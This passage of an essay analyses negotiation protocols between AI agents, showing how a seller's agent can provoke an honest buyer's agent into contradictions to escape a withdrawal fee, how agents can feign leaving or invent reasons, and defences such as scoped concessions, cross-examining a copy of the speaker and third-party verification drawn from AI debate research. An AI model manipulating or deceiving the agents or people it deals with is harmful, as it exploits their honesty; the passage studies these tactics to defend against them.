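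These studies don't show that software agents behave the same way. Qian found that two language models became much more certain of an answer once they had stated it, which suggests that some agents might. But a protocol with fixed concessions can be exploited even if the agents have no such tendency. Unlike Cialdini's students, who could still refuse once they knew the time, the buyer's agent in the delivery example is not free to refuse.

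### Provoking a break-off

A manipulator can also exploit an abandonment rule if leaving over a contradiction cancels what the parties owe each other. In the earlier contract, the price was 90 euros and the withdrawal fee was 20. If another customer now offers 150 and the buyer's agent contradicts itself, the seller's agent can leave without paying the fee.

If an honest partner changed its answers as often as GPT-4o did when it reconsidered alone in Hao and colleagues' test, 37 percent of the time, one request to reconsider would save the seller's agent 7.40 euros on average. Three requests about separate statements would produce at least one contradiction 75 percent of the time. The threat to leave, which was meant to deter lying, therefore gives the seller's agent a reason to confuse an honest partner.

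An agent can also pretend that it is about to leave. In Sklar and colleagues' example of a car sale, the buyer acts as if the price is too high to continue negotiating, hoping for a concession. If the protocol lets an agent leave over any contradiction, the buyer can use one as an excuse for threatening to leave, and the seller will find it hard to tell whether the objection is sincere.

### Three defences

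The buyer's agent can defend against the delivery trap by limiting the scope of its concession. It could say that speed matters most for this order, provided that express delivery costs no more than 20 euros extra. It could then turn down the 40-euro offer without contradicting itself. A protocol could also let concessions about preferences expire when the parties change the subject.

The same limit would be harmful for facts, which should carry over from one subject to the next. If "in stock" applied only while the parties discussed price, the seller's agent could say "not in stock" when they turned to delivery, and nobody could object.

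A right to clarify protects a party whose words have more than one meaning. In another example from Venant and Asher, a speaker says "N. isn't coming to the meeting. It's been cancelled." The listener takes this to mean that N. isn't coming because the meeting was cancelled, and objects that N. is ill. The speaker answers that the meeting was cancelled because N. isn't coming. Both readings are reasonable, and a rule that held the speaker to the listener's reading would punish the speaker for a misunderstanding.

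But choosing a meaning after the objection is what the dishonest debater did with the iceberg. Cross-examination can help tell the two cases apart. If a copy of the speaker from before the objection gives the same meaning, the protocol can accept the clarification. If it doesn't, the protocol can treat the new meaning as a revision and require the speaker to give a reason for it. Where no copy exists, the listener can ask what a word means before revealing what depends on it. For example, a buyer's agent would ask "In stock where?" before saying that the part must be collected from the local depot.

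An agent caught in a contradiction can retract a statement by giving reasons. The buyer's agent could explain that speed was its main concern while the machine was down, and that the machine is running again. The seller's agent gains little from having drawn out the concession, because the buyer's agent can withdraw it. A liar can also retract a statement by adding an invented reason to its set *J*, so the other party still has to check the reason.

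None of the three prevents a manipulator from provoking contradictions just to waste time, or from refusing every explanation and leaving anyway. To remove the incentive for either tactic, the protocol has to separate leaving from deciding who was at fault. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a debate model with this feature. A prover makes a series of claims, and a cross-examiner accepts each one or aborts. When it aborts, a verifier rules on the disputed claim, and the side that was right about it wins.

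Under a similar rule, the seller's agent with the better offer could still leave after provoking a contradiction, but it would owe the 20 euros unless a third party found that the buyer's agent had broken the contract. Changing an answer about delivery times wouldn't break it. The third party has to be paid, so the rule makes more sense for a large order than for a single part at 90 euros.
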